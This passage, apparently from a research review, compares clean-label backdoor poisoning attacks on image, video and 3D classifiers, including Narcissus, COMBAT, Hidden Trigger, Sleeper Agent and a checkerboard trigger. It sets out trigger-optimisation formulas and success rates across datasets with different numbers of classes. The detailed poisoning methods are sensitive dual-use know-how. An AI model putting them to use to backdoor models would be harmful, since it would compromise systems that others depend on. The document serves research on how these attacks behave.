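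The attacker needs data from the target class but not from the victim's other classes. Zeng and colleagues train the surrogate first on similar public images, such as other people's faces if the victim is building a face recogniser, and then briefly on the target class. The victim's network can have a different architecture from the surrogate. Across nine pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 82.05% to 100%.

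Narcissus was tested on three datasets with very different numbers of classes. The table compares its success rate in percent with those of the label-consistent attack and a corner pattern with wrong labels, all using the same number of altered images. PubFig contains photographs of public figures, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Images altered | Narcissus | Label-consistent | Corner pattern, wrong labels |
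| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25 | 97.36 | 3.21 | 88.12 |
| PubFig | 83 | 3 | 99.89 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 50 | 85.81 | 1.72 | 0.39 |

Three photographs were enough on PubFig. Zeng and colleagues think PubFig was an easy case for their method because the images are large and because faces vary less than general photographs, which makes it easier to find a pattern that strongly indicates one person.

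All the Narcissus results in the table rely on test-time amplification. The trigger changed training images by at most 16/255 per colour value and test images by up to three times as much. When Huynh and colleagues tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 images and no amplification, it succeeded 47.86% of the time. Amplification helps because a stronger trigger more easily outweighs the source image's content. Turner and colleagues saw a similar effect with their four-corner pattern. Whenever a faint version worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version worked almost every time.

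A trigger that resembles the target class still competes with the image's own content. *Wicked Oddities* combined Narcissus, whose trigger is optimised for the target class, with its own selection method, again using 25 CIFAR-10 images. The average success rate over three runs was 13.06% with images that were easy to classify, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with hard ones.

### Training the trigger and the surrogate together

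Narcissus calculates its trigger using a surrogate model trained without poisoned data, although the victim model will be trained with it. Huynh and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the best trigger depends on the poisoned model, which itself depends on the trigger.

The COMBAT attack alternates between training two networks, a generator and a surrogate. The generator produces a slightly different trigger for each image. The surrogate trains on a mixture of clean images and target-class images with the current trigger, as the victim's model would. After each surrogate update, the generator adjusts its triggers so that the surrogate assigns triggered images from every class to the target. This directly addresses the test-time half of the problem, because the generator is trained on trucks and frogs even though the attacker will poison only birds. However, the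 attacker needs data from all the classes.

Huynh and colleagues compared COMBAT with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, including Sleeper Agent, which perturbs target-class images so that they produce nearly the same gradients as marked and mislabelled images from another class. This is meant to make correctly labelled images influence training as strongly as dirty-label ones. The table shows attack success rates in percent, without amplification for Narcissus. The budgets differ between methods, and the corner patterns in the first two rows are fully visible.

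| Attack | Half of the class poisoned (2,500 images) | 25 images poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corner pattern (BadNets) | 5.49 | 0.79 |
| Label-consistent | 65.69 | 0.79 |
| SIG | 69.35 | 0.27 |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.90 | 9.06 |
| Narcissus | 89.09 | 47.86 |
| COMBAT | 97.73 | 72.31 |

The two attacks that fit the trigger to the target class did best in both columns, and their lead was much larger with 25 images. This is consistent with the trigger competing against the image's natural features, since an arbitrary trigger needs many repetitions before the model relies on it as much as on those features, while a well-chosen one needs few.

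Their success may have another cause. A trigger that looks enough like the target class may fool even a model trained on clean data, in which case it is an ordinary adversarial perturbation and the poisoned data contribute little. Huynh and colleagues found this in an early version of COMBAT, whose triggers succeeded 91.29% of the time against a clean model and 94.72% against a poisoned one. They then added a penalty for triggers that make a clean classifier misclassify marked images. With the penalty, success was 6.60% on a clean model and 97.73% on a poisoned one, so almost all of the effect came from the poisoned training data. Comparisons between attacks should include a test on a clean model, because a high success rate alone doesn't show that a model learned the trigger.

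COMBAT also reached 99.84% on a set of celebrity faces that Huynh and colleagues divided into eight classes, but only 83.78% on ten classes of ImageNet. It transferred well to most other architectures. The exception was a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet subset, where success dropped to 23.11%. Huynh and colleagues put this down to the small size of the dataset, 13,000 images. (They also built a version that can target any class, which involves poisoning every class.)

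### What competition predicts when there are many classes

In this explanation, the trigger competes with the rest of each marked image, so the number of classes matters little. If this competition is the main obstacle, a strong enough trigger should work even when the target class is small and the dataset has hundreds of others. The Narcissus results on PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet fit that prediction. The attack worked despite being limited to images from one class, because it needed only three images on PubFig and fifty on Tiny-ImageNet.

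The results for COMBAT don't yet help test the prediction, because Huynh and colleagues used datasets with at most ten classes. They also poisoned 5% of the training data in their main experiments, which is impossible in a balanced dataset with more than twenty classes. In 2026, researchers re-evaluated several of these attacks with more classes.

Competition between the trigger and the image's own content may not explain why the attack weakens with more classes. Suppose a dataset of the same total size is divided into more classes, and the attacker poisons the same number of images. Each class is smaller, so the poisoned images make up a larger share of the target class. For each poisoned image, there are fewer clean ones to reinforce the class's natural features, so the trigger should, if anything, be easier to learn.

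In PointCBA, with the global poisoning rate fixed, the altered shapes made up a larger share of an average class on ModelNet40 than on ShapeNetPart, yet the attack was much weaker on ModelNet40. Narcissus shows a milder version of the same pattern. It poisoned 0.5% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 10% on Tiny-ImageNet, but did better on CIFAR-10. Competition between the trigger and the natural features can explain the large gap between clean-label and dirty-label attacks on a single dataset, but it doesn't by itself predict that the gap will widen as classes are added. It would predict this only if natural features were easier to learn in datasets with many classes, or if the trigger had more to overcome at test time.

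The dirty-label results on Tiny-ImageNet support the same conclusion. The corner pattern succeeded 88.12% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 25 mislabelled images, but 0.39% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet with 50, which is the same share of the training data. Blend succeeded 0.47% of the time in the same Tiny-ImageNet setting. Only the trigger supports the label in a mislabelled image, so this kind of competition can't have caused those failures.

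## Third explanation: many source classes and few examples of each

Datasets with more classes also tend to have more varied source images, fewer examples of the target class and larger pictures, in which a small mark is easier to miss. The third explanation is that these differences weaken clean-label attacks. They affect mislabelled examples as well as correctly labelled ones, so they could also explain why dirty-label attacks that worked on CIFAR-10 failed on Tiny-ImageNet.

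### Redirecting one class or any class

How much content a trigger must override depends on the attacker's goal. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes class-specific attacks, in which the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, from class-agnostic attacks, in which it works on inputs from any class. A class-specific attack might only need to make the model classify trucks as birds, while a class-agnostic attack needs the same trigger to work on trucks, frogs, ships and every other class. Most attacks are class-agnostic, according to the review.

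For a single source class s, the success rate is a_s = P[ f(T(x)) = t | y = s ]. If the classes have equally many test images, the any-source rate is the average over all the other classes:

attack success rate = (1/(K − 1)) Σ a_s, summed over all s ≠ t

Adding classes lowers this average if the new classes are harder to redirect than the old ones, or if covering them takes poison away from the old ones. The number of classes alone doesn't lower it. For example, if a trigger redirects nine classes every time and ten new ones half the time, adding the new classes lowers the average from 100% to 74%.

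### Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) compared the two goals directly. In its attack, the trigger never appears in the training data. The attack works in feature space, the lists of numbers a network computes from images before it picks a class. Images close together in feature space tend to be assigned the same class, even if they look different to a person.

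The attacker takes a source image, say a truck, and pastes the trigger patch on it to get s̃. The attacker then looks for an image z that looks like a given bird picture t but has nearly the same features as the patched truck:

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

Here f denotes the model's features rather than its final answer, and most experiments use ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Since z looks like a bird, the label "bird" is correct. But training the model to classify z as a bird also moves the boundary between the classes, so patched trucks end up on the bird side.

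A single poisoned image would work for little more than one truck with the patch in one place. Saha and colleagues therefore optimised many poisoned images together. At each step they drew random source images and pasted the patch at random positions. They then paired each poisoned image with a patched image nearby in feature space and moved the poisoned image closer to it. The final poisoned images are spread over the region of feature space that patched source images occupy.

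They then tested the attack on 20 random ImageNet classes with around 1,100 training images each. They added 400 poisoned images to the target class and trained only the last layer of an existing network. The attack succeeded 69.3% of the time with one chosen source class and 30.7% when any class could be the source, compared with 5% by chance. Saha and colleagues explain that source images from many classes vary so much that a small set of altered target images can't represent them all in feature space. If the 400 poisoned images were divided evenly among the 19 source classes, each class would have about 21.

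This is good evidence for the third explanation because K, the class sizes and the image size were the same in both tests. However, the one-source results varied a lot between pairs of classes, with a reported spread of ±14.8 points.

A further test suggests that source variety isn't the only cause. Saha and colleagues ran the one-source attack on a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the success rate with 400 poisoned images fell to 36%. There was still one source class, so a wider range of sources can't explain the drop. Perhaps the attack succeeded less often because the model could mistake a patched truck for any of 998 classes other than the target, and none of those mistakes counts as a success. With 1,000 poisoned images, the success rate rose to 63.4%.

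These results depend heavily on the victim keeping the features that the attacker used. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 with 69% success in a set-up close to the original, but measured as little as 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18, a more widely used network. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 data poisoned this way and got an average success rate of 4.09%. That experiment used ten classes and one source class, so the attack can fail almost completely even without the difficulties that many classes bring.

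Sleeper Agent, the gradient-matching attack that Souri and colleagues proposed instead, averaged 80.47% in the same test. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it reached 44% after altering 0.05% of the training images, again with one chosen source class. The same score would be a much stronger result for an attack that worked from any source class. Souri and colleagues also found that success varied greatly with the pair of classes, partly because some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even with the patch on it.

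### Four conditions from a study of video

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) listed four conditions under which existing attacks are likely to fail: inputs with more dimensions, such as video; high resolution; many classes with few examples each, which they call a sparse dataset; and correct labels. They tested the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues on five datasets, always poisoning 30% of the target class with a patch that covered 1% of the picture. The datasets included VOC2012, a collection of photographs; UCF-101, a collection of video clips of human actions; and VOC2012-10 and UCF-10, which each contain ten classes picked at random from the full versions.

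| Dataset | Classes (K) | Input | Sparse, according to Zhao and colleagues | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | images, 32 × 32 | no | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | images, 32 × 32 | yes | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | 10 | images, 224 × 224 | no | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | 10 | video, 224 × 224 | no | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | video, 224 × 224 | yes | 1.1% |

The attack did worst where all four conditions held, but the table is weaker evidence for the effect of each condition separately. The attack scored higher on UCF-10 than on VOC2012-10, so using video instead of still images didn't hurt it in this comparison. The low score on VOC2012-10 may not be due to resolution alone. Zhao and colleagues count that dataset as not sparse, but elsewhere in the paper they call the full VOC2012 sparse because it has only around 400 images per class, and selecting ten of its classes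 doesn't add images to them.

Their own attack replaces the fixed patch with a universal adversarial trigger. They start with a model trained on clean data and look for the patch p that best pushes videos from every other class towards the target:

p* = argmin Σ L(F(x with p in the corner), t), summed over videos x from all classes except t

Here F is the clean model. The attacker builds up the patch over 2,000 small steps, each using ten random videos, so changes made for one set of videos carry over to the next. Before stamping the patch on target-class videos, the attacker also perturbs those videos to weaken their natural features, as Turner and colleagues did. The attacker needs data from all the classes and must know the victim model's architecture.

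With the same poisoning rate, this attack succeeded 82.2% of the time on UCF-101. Across ten target classes, its success rate ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%, while the older attack never exceeded 3.8%. Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack's parts separately. On UCF-101, a fixed patch succeeded 0.0% of the time, whether or not they weakened the videos' natural features. The universal trigger succeeded 61.1% of the time without that weakening and 82.2% with it. On HMDB-51, a video dataset with 51 classes, the weakening raised the universal trigger's success rate from 69.2% to 81.0%.

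Weakening the natural features is the standard remedy for the competition described in the second explanation, but on its own it did not help here. The improvement came from a trigger fitted in advance to the whole range of source videos. This fits the third explanation, but the second could also account for it, because such a trigger also has features of the target class. Part of the trigger's success may not come from the poison, because Zhao and colleagues designed it to fool a clean model.

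### Three ways to change a dataset

The two conditions tend to occur together, but an example can separate them. Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 1,000 pictures each, and the attacker poisons 100 pictures of the target class. One way to double the number of classes, K, is to collect ten new classes with 1,000 pictures each. Another is to keep the same pictures and split every class in two, so that "bird" becomes "songbird" and "waterbird".

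| Dataset | K | Pictures in the target class | Variety of source pictures | In-class rate | Global rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 1,000 | nine kinds of object | 10% | 1% |
| Ten classes added | 20 | 1,000 | nineteen kinds of object | 10% | 0.5% |
| Every class split | 20 | 500 | almost unchanged | 20% | 1% |

Adding classes increases the variety of sources without changing the size of the target class. If the attack weakened only when classes were added, a shortage of target-class examples couldn't be the reason. Splitting existing classes shrinks the target class but barely changes the variety of sources, so variety couldn't be the reason if the attack weakened only when classes were split. The third factor, picture size, can be changed with K fixed at ten by using larger versions of the same pictures.

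Going from UCF-10 to UCF-101 resembles adding classes. The ten classes in UCF-10 come from the same collection as the other 91, so they should have about as many clips each. The attack poisoned 30% of the target class both times, but its success rate fell from 47.2% to 1.1%. A shortage of examples per class can't easily explain this drop. However, the global poisoning rate also fell about tenfold, and separating its effect from that of the number of classes requires a test with a fixed amount of poison.

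Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is closer to splitting classes, but CIFAR-100 contains different images, so the variety of sources may have changed too. With 30% of the target class poisoned, the number of poisoned images fell from 1,500 to 150.

### Fewer examples per class

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* tests small classes at K = 10. It cut CIFAR-10 to 100 images per class and used six older attacks to poison 20 of the target class's 100 images. None succeeded more than 11% of the time. COMBAT scored 10.77%, although Huynh and colleagues had measured 72.31% with 25 poisoned images on the full dataset. Both datasets have the same ten classes, so neither K nor the variety of sources can explain the difference.

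Competition from clean images of the same class doesn't easily explain it either, because the poisoned images made up 20% of the small class instead of 0.5%. The shortage of examples may hurt the attacker as much as the victim, since COMBAT needs data from all the classes to make its triggers. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that an attack's success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the poisoned percentage stays the same.

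Some attacks still work when classes are small. On eight classes of celebrity faces, also with 100 images each, Narcissus reached 73.20%. The 2026 paper's own attack, InvLBA, reached 98.27% on the reduced CIFAR-10. It hides the trigger in synthetic images by altering the compressed representations that an image generator turns into images. It also adds four synthetic images for every real one, which makes the target class five times larger and partly avoids the shortage.

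### Larger images

The label-consistent attack can also fail on high-resolution images when there are only ten classes. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,000 training images per class. With 5% of the training data poisoned, or about half the target class, the attack succeeded 15.03% of the time. At poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, its success rate never exceeded 19.05%.

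Their own attack trains a network to generate a different trigger for each image. On target-class images, which the attacker will poison, the trigger pushes a clean model away from the correct answer, so that natural features help the model less. On all other images, which the attacker will use at test time, the trigger pushes the model towards the target class. The attack reached 95.49% with a perturbation budget of 25/255 and 98.98% with 30/255.

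These results are less decisive for two reasons. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network for only one pass through the data, which gave the older attack little time to take effect. Their own triggers also started with an advantage, because at budgets of 15/255 and above they already fooled the clean model 41% to 46% of the time.

With a patch, the difficulty may come from how little of the picture it covers. In two-class tests on ImageNet, Saha and colleagues varied the width of their patch and measured how often the poisoned model still recognised patched source images. It recognised 63.0% of them with a patch 15 pixels wide, 43.7% with 30 pixels and 11.8% with 60 pixels. The widest patch covers about 7% of a 224 by 224 picture and the narrowest less than 0.5%. But size can't be the only problem, because the label-consistent attack still failed when Luo and colleagues used a patch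 50 pixels wide.

A trigger that covers the whole image grows with the image, so larger images are not necessarily harder to attack. The 2026 augmentation paper compared ten ImageNet classes with the reduced CIFAR-10, using 100 images per class in both. COMBAT did much better on ImageNet (40.89% against 10.77%), Narcissus did somewhat better, and InvLBA did worse (72.44% against 98.27%). Yang and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned images on IN-100 as on CIFAR-100, and a larger perturbation budget, although both datasets have the same number of classes. They chose those amounts themselves, so the comparison suggests that larger images were harder to attack with their trigger but doesn't measure how much harder.

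### More classes to redirect

The results for InvLBA also include datasets with more classes. All the figures are any-source success rates with 20% of the target class poisoned.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Real images per class, on average | InvLBA success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 100 | 72.44% |
| Pets | 37 | 104 | 69.12% |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 30 | 53.15% |
| Cars | 196 | 42 | 39.91% |

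The first two rows have almost the same class size. K nearly quadruples between them, but success falls by only 3.3 points. (The victim network was larger for the last three datasets, which may have affected the comparison.) Success falls more on Caltech-101 and Cars, where classes are also less than half as big.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* attributes the low success rate on Cars to its 196 classes. Class size alone wouldn't explain it, because Caltech-101 has fewer images per class and a higher success rate. Variety in what the source images show wouldn't explain it either, because every picture in Cars shows a car, while Caltech-101 includes many kinds of object. If the number of classes is to blame, a likelier reason, suggested by the 1,000-class test of Hidden Trigger, is that a triggered image can be assigned to many more classes other than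 the target, and in Cars most of those classes look very much like the target.

Some attacks still work with many source classes, as Zeng and colleagues showed with Narcissus on Tiny-ImageNet. Hidden Trigger has to divide its poisoned images among the source classes they imitate, so each additional class leaves fewer for the rest. Narcissus uses all its poisoned images to strengthen one pattern, and a pattern strong enough to override one kind of image will often override others.

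## Does the number of classes matter when the amount of poison is held fixed?

"The amount of poison" can mean the number of altered examples (m), their share of the whole dataset (m/N), or their share of the target class (m/N_t). Adding classes to a balanced dataset changes at least one of the three, so anyone who studies the effect of K must choose which to keep constant. Zhao and colleagues, for example, kept the share of the target class constant in their video tests and let the share of the whole dataset fall.

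### Another look at the ModelNet40 experiment

Wei and colleagues built subsets of ModelNet40 with different numbers of classes and found that PointCBA scored below 40% when there were more than 30 classes. They don't restate the poisoning rate for this experiment, but they say they used the settings of their main comparison, where the rate was 1% of the dataset. That statement describes how they applied their own watermark, so we can only infer that PointCBA had the same rate, though it probably did. In the main comparison, PointCBA at 1% scored 31.3% on all 40 classes, which is consistent with the result for more than 30 classes.

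If the global rate stayed at 1%, the other two measures of poison rose as classes were added. The table shows this for equal classes of 246 shapes, the ModelNet40 average. The counts are approximate because real class sizes vary and Wei and colleagues may not have used every shape in each class.

| Classes (K) | Training shapes | Shapes altered at 1% | Share of the target class altered | Highest possible global rate |
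| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2,460 | 25 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 4,920 | 49 | 20% | 5% |
| 30 | 7,380 | 74 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 9,840 | 98 | 40% | 2.5% |

With forty classes, the attacker altered about four times as many shapes as with ten, and four times as large a share of the target class, but didn't reach the 1/K ceiling. More poison normally makes an attack stronger, yet PointCBA got weaker. So neither the ceiling alone nor a shortage of poisoned examples can explain the drop.

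The experiment does not test the effect of the ceiling, because forty classes are too few to reach it. At a poisoning rate of 1%, classes of equal size would hit the ceiling only at K = 100.

The other is that classes in ModelNet40 are unequal, so a small target class could have been close to its own limit. The 98 altered shapes would be more than 80% of a class of 120, perhaps enough to make the model fail on ordinary members of that class, as Turner and colleagues saw when they poisoned a whole class. The accuracy figures show no obvious sign of this. PointNet trained on PointCBA's data classified 88.8% of ordinary ModelNet40 shapes correctly, compared with 89.2% for a clean model. Failing on a whole class of average size would lower accuracy by over two points, but failing on a very small class might lower it by less than one, so the overall accuracy can't rule this out.

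This defence has a problem even if the target class was small, because having very few clean examples to compete with the trigger should have made it easier rather than harder to learn.

Everything outside the target class did change with K. Each added class brought new shapes for the trigger to redirect and a new label the model could give them. This is closer to the third explanation than to the first, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the new shapes from that of the new labels.

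### A trigger designed to stand out

The *Checkerboard* study, from May 2026, tests the same kind of trigger pattern on datasets with ten and a hundred classes. This makes it useful here, because Narcissus and COMBAT compute their triggers from data, so changing the dataset changes the trigger too. Yang and colleagues observe that the natural content of the poisoned images varies from one image to the next, while the trigger stays the same. They look for the pattern that stands out most from this variation for a given size of change.

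To measure how much a pattern stands out, they use the Fisher discriminant ratio, an old statistic for how well a single weighted sum of measurements separates two groups. It divides the squared distance between the groups' averages by the sum of the variation within each. Suppose every image x becomes x + αδ, where δ is the pattern and α its strength. The average shifts by αδ and the variation stays the same, so the ratio for the best weighted sum w is

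separability = max over w of (α wᵀδ)² / (2 wᵀΣw) = (α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much each pixel value varies and how each pair of pixel values varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to changes in directions where natural images vary little.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. Brightening both by one unit gives δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Brightening one by one unit and darkening the other by the same amount gives 2/0.1, or 20. The second change is 19 times as conspicuous by this measure, because real photographs seldom contain it.

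An attacker who has no images can't estimate Σ. Yang and colleagues therefore replace its inverse with a simple assumption, that each pixel resembles the ones above, below and beside it. They also use the same pattern in the red, green and blue channels, so that it changes only brightness. If g_i is the pattern's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1, the problem becomes

maximise λ Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β Σ g_i²

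where the first sum covers all pairs of adjacent pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Each term in the first sum is largest when the two neighbours are +1 and −1. On a square grid, a checkerboard gives every adjacent pair opposite signs at once, so it is the best possible pattern whatever the values of λ and β. The only other solution is the same checkerboard with its signs reversed.

This proves that a checkerboard stands out under the stated assumptions, but not that a network will learn to use it, which Yang and colleagues test separately with experiments. They tried eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each on 20 images of the target class with a budget of 10/255 and no test-time amplification.

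| Pattern | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Random colour noise | 0.64% |
| Random black-and-white noise | 4.15% |
| Computed from CIFAR-10's covariance, any colours | 10.23% |
| Computed from CIFAR-10's covariance, brightness only | 93.48% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

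The choice of pattern matters a lot. All eight patterns appeared on the same number of images in the same class, but they ranged from almost never working to almost always working. The theory accounts for only part of this. The third pattern barely worked, even though it comes from the original formula, with the covariance measured on all 50,000 images and no assumption about neighbours. However, the search for it wasn't guaranteed to find the best solution. Restricting the pattern to brightness made it about nine times as effective, although a restriction can't raise the highest separability available. Horizontal and vertical stripes score the same on the neighbour-based measure for square images, but their success rates differ by more than 25 points. An effective pattern has to be both unusual and easy for the network to learn.

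The checkerboard has nothing to do with any class, which matters for the question of class numbers. If it redirects images from 99 classes, that can't be because the attacker fitted it to those classes, as Zhao and colleagues did with their video trigger.

### Ten classes against a hundred

Yang and colleagues used four datasets in their main tests. CelebA-8 consists of celebrity faces sorted into eight classes by whether the person is wearing heavy makeup, has a slightly open mouth and is smiling. The last column gives the average success rate over eight target classes for CelebA-8 and ten for each of the other datasets.

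| Dataset | Classes (K) | Images altered | Share of dataset | Share of target class | Budget | Success, main target | Success, average of targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.72% | 93.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10/255 | 96.39% | 97.60% |
| CelebA-8 | 8 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16/255 | 83.76% | 82.92% |

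Going from ten classes to a hundred on the CIFAR datasets did not weaken the attack. The lowest success rate for any of the ten CIFAR-100 targets was 95.65%, higher than for seven of the ten targets on CIFAR-10. The attack also worked beyond the easy source classes. Yang and colleagues average the success rates of the 99 source classes, so an average of 96.39% means that the trigger failed completely on at most three of them.

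This is strong evidence that a clean-label attack can work with a hundred classes, and that one pattern can work on images from 99 source classes. It is weaker evidence that the number of classes has no effect, because the attack on CIFAR-100 used 50 images, compared with 20 on CIFAR-10, and they made up 25 times as large a share of the target class. With only 20 images, the attack on CIFAR-100 might have done much worse. The success rates are also so close to 100% that a real difference in difficulty might not show.

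K alone predicts little about how well the attack works. The attack did worse on IN-100 than on CIFAR-100, which has the same K, despite having far more poison. Yang and colleagues attribute this to IN-100's larger images and more varied textures. They suggest that CelebA-8 was easy because its aligned faces and smooth backgrounds make a checkerboard stand out. Both explanations fit the principle behind the trigger, but they were made after the fact. The poisoning rates don't predict which datasets are harder either. The attack did best where the poisoned share of the target class was smallest, at 20 of 46,088 images, and worst where it was largest.

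The type of network also mattered more than the step from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the checkerboard succeeded 98.83% of the time on a DenseNet-121 but only 35.77% on a small vision transformer. With 100 poisoned images, the transformer's rate rose to 53.58%. The attack worked better on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the poisoned IN-100. It succeeded 79.21% of the time, close to the 82.13% for a pretrained ResNet-50, though the pretraining had already included all hundred classes. Comparing a transformer trained on ten classes with a ResNet trained on a hundred would therefore make it look as if more classes help the attacker.

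### How much the poison count matters

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images. On IN-100, raising it from 460 to 520, or from about 35% to 40% of the target class, increased the attack's success rate from 59.23% to 83.76%. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image out of 50,000 gave a success rate of 74.41%, and the next 19 added only 21 points.

When the curve is steep, a comparison between datasets depends heavily on the number of poisoned images chosen. An experimenter who chose 460 images for IN-100 would report that success fell by 36 points between CIFAR-10 and IN-100, while one who chose 520 would report a fall of 12. Either could be correct for their own setting. Comparing whole curves, or the number of poisoned images needed to reach a given success rate, would be a better test of whether more classes make an attack harder than comparing single points.

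The IN-100 results are some evidence that the ceiling matters when it is stated as a count, m ≤ N_t. An attack that needs 520 images can't be carried out on a class of 500, the class size in CIFAR-100, although an attack on a smaller class might need fewer.

The number of other classes doesn't directly affect that limit. If an attacker altered the same 520 images in a version of the data with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classes were about as large as the target class in IN-100, the global rate would fall from 0.4% to about 0.04%, but the attacker would have the same number of images left to poison. The 1/K formula describes the fall in the global rate, but a model that learns the trigger from target-class images may be little affected by how many other images there are. Yang and colleagues didn't test this larger version.

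### Why the scores for Narcissus and COMBAT disagree

In the same study, Yang and colleagues reran Narcissus and COMBAT, the two attacks that tailor their triggers to the target class. Their scores were far lower than those in the original Narcissus and COMBAT papers. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. For the two rows with 500 images, Yang and colleagues say they used each attack's published settings.

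| Attack | Who ran it | Images altered | Training budget | Test-time budget | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 48/255 | 97.36% |
| Narcissus | Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 47.86% |
| Narcissus | Huynh and colleagues | 2,500 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 89.09% |
| Narcissus | Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 0.53% |
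| Narcissus | Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 0.97% |
| Narcissus | Yang and colleagues | 500 | published | published | 50.1% |
| COMBAT | Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 72.31% |
| COMBAT | Huynh and colleagues | 2,500 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 97.73% |
| COMBAT | Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 6.08% |
| COMBAT | Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 23.17% |
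| COMBAT | Yang and colleagues | 500 | published | published | 92.18% |

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues tested the attacks with the number of images and the training budget they had chosen for the checkerboard. That is a reasonable way to compare attacks under those limits. But they picked limits at which their own attack works very well, so a rival's low score doesn't mean it fails under the conditions it was designed for.

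For COMBAT, the difference in limits can probably explain most of the gap. Huynh and colleagues tested few images with the larger budget, and a small budget with many images. Even at 4/255, COMBAT succeeded 83.20% of the time with 2,500 images. They never combined 20 images with 10/255, and the two restrictions could weaken the attack much more together than either does alone. The two sets of results look compatible, since COMBAT reached 92.18% when Yang and colleagues allowed 500 images, which is between Huynh and colleagues' results for 25 and 2,500 images.

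Narcissus is harder to reconcile. Removing test-time amplification explains the loss of about half of the original score, as the first two rows of the table show, but not the rest of the fall to 0.53%. The reduction from 25 images to 20 is small. A lower perturbation budget should weaken the attack, but Zeng and colleagues tested much lower ones and still measured an average of 30.6% at 2/255. Even if they tripled the trigger at test time as usual, it reached only 6/255, which is weaker than the trigger in the rerun.

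The choice of target doesn't seem to be the answer either, because Yang and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues both targeted the first CIFAR-10 class, while Zeng and colleagues targeted birds. The training schedules differ. Zeng and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues trained the victim for 200 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues trained it for 100, with a higher initial learning rate than Huynh and colleagues used. The surrogates may differ as well. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on Tiny-ImageNet and then briefly on birds, while Yang and colleagues specify only that they matched the surrogate's architecture to the victim's. Any of these differences could matter, but none of the three groups ran tests that would show which one does.

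The conflict is sharper with 500 images, where Yang and colleagues altered 20 times as many images as Zeng and colleagues and got about half the success rate. They don't say whether the published settings included the tripled trigger at test time. If they left it out, 50.1% is roughly in line with Huynh and colleagues' 47.86%, although it took many more images. If they included it, the two papers report conflicting results for the same attack in nearly the same conditions, and one of the implementations may have a problem.

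Not every older attack did poorly in the reruns. SIG, the stripe pattern, reached 92.5% success with 500 images under its published settings, while Huynh and colleagues measured 69.35% with 2,500. Differences this large between research groups are a good reason not to read much into a modest change in success between two datasets, especially when the two numbers come from different groups.

The disagreement also affects what we can conclude from Narcissus about the number of classes. In the original paper, Narcissus did worse on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that more classes weaken it. In the reruns without amplification, its success rate instead rose from 0.53% on CIFAR-10 to 11.42% on CIFAR-100. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the global rate stayed constant in the original comparison and more than doubled in the reruns, but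 neither comparison isolates the effect of K.

COMBAT's scores in the reruns follow the amount of poison more closely than the number of classes. It reached 6.08% on CIFAR-10, 4.77% on CIFAR-100 and 57.68% on IN-100, where the attacker had 520 images and a budget of 16/255. That is close to the 59.23% that the checkerboard reached on IN-100 with 460 images. Of the ten attacks compared, five scored higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 and five scored lower, but most were close to zero on both, where small differences mean little. One of the few large changes was an increase from 34.99% to 83.30% for BAAT, which uses an image editor to change a meaningful attribute of the picture.

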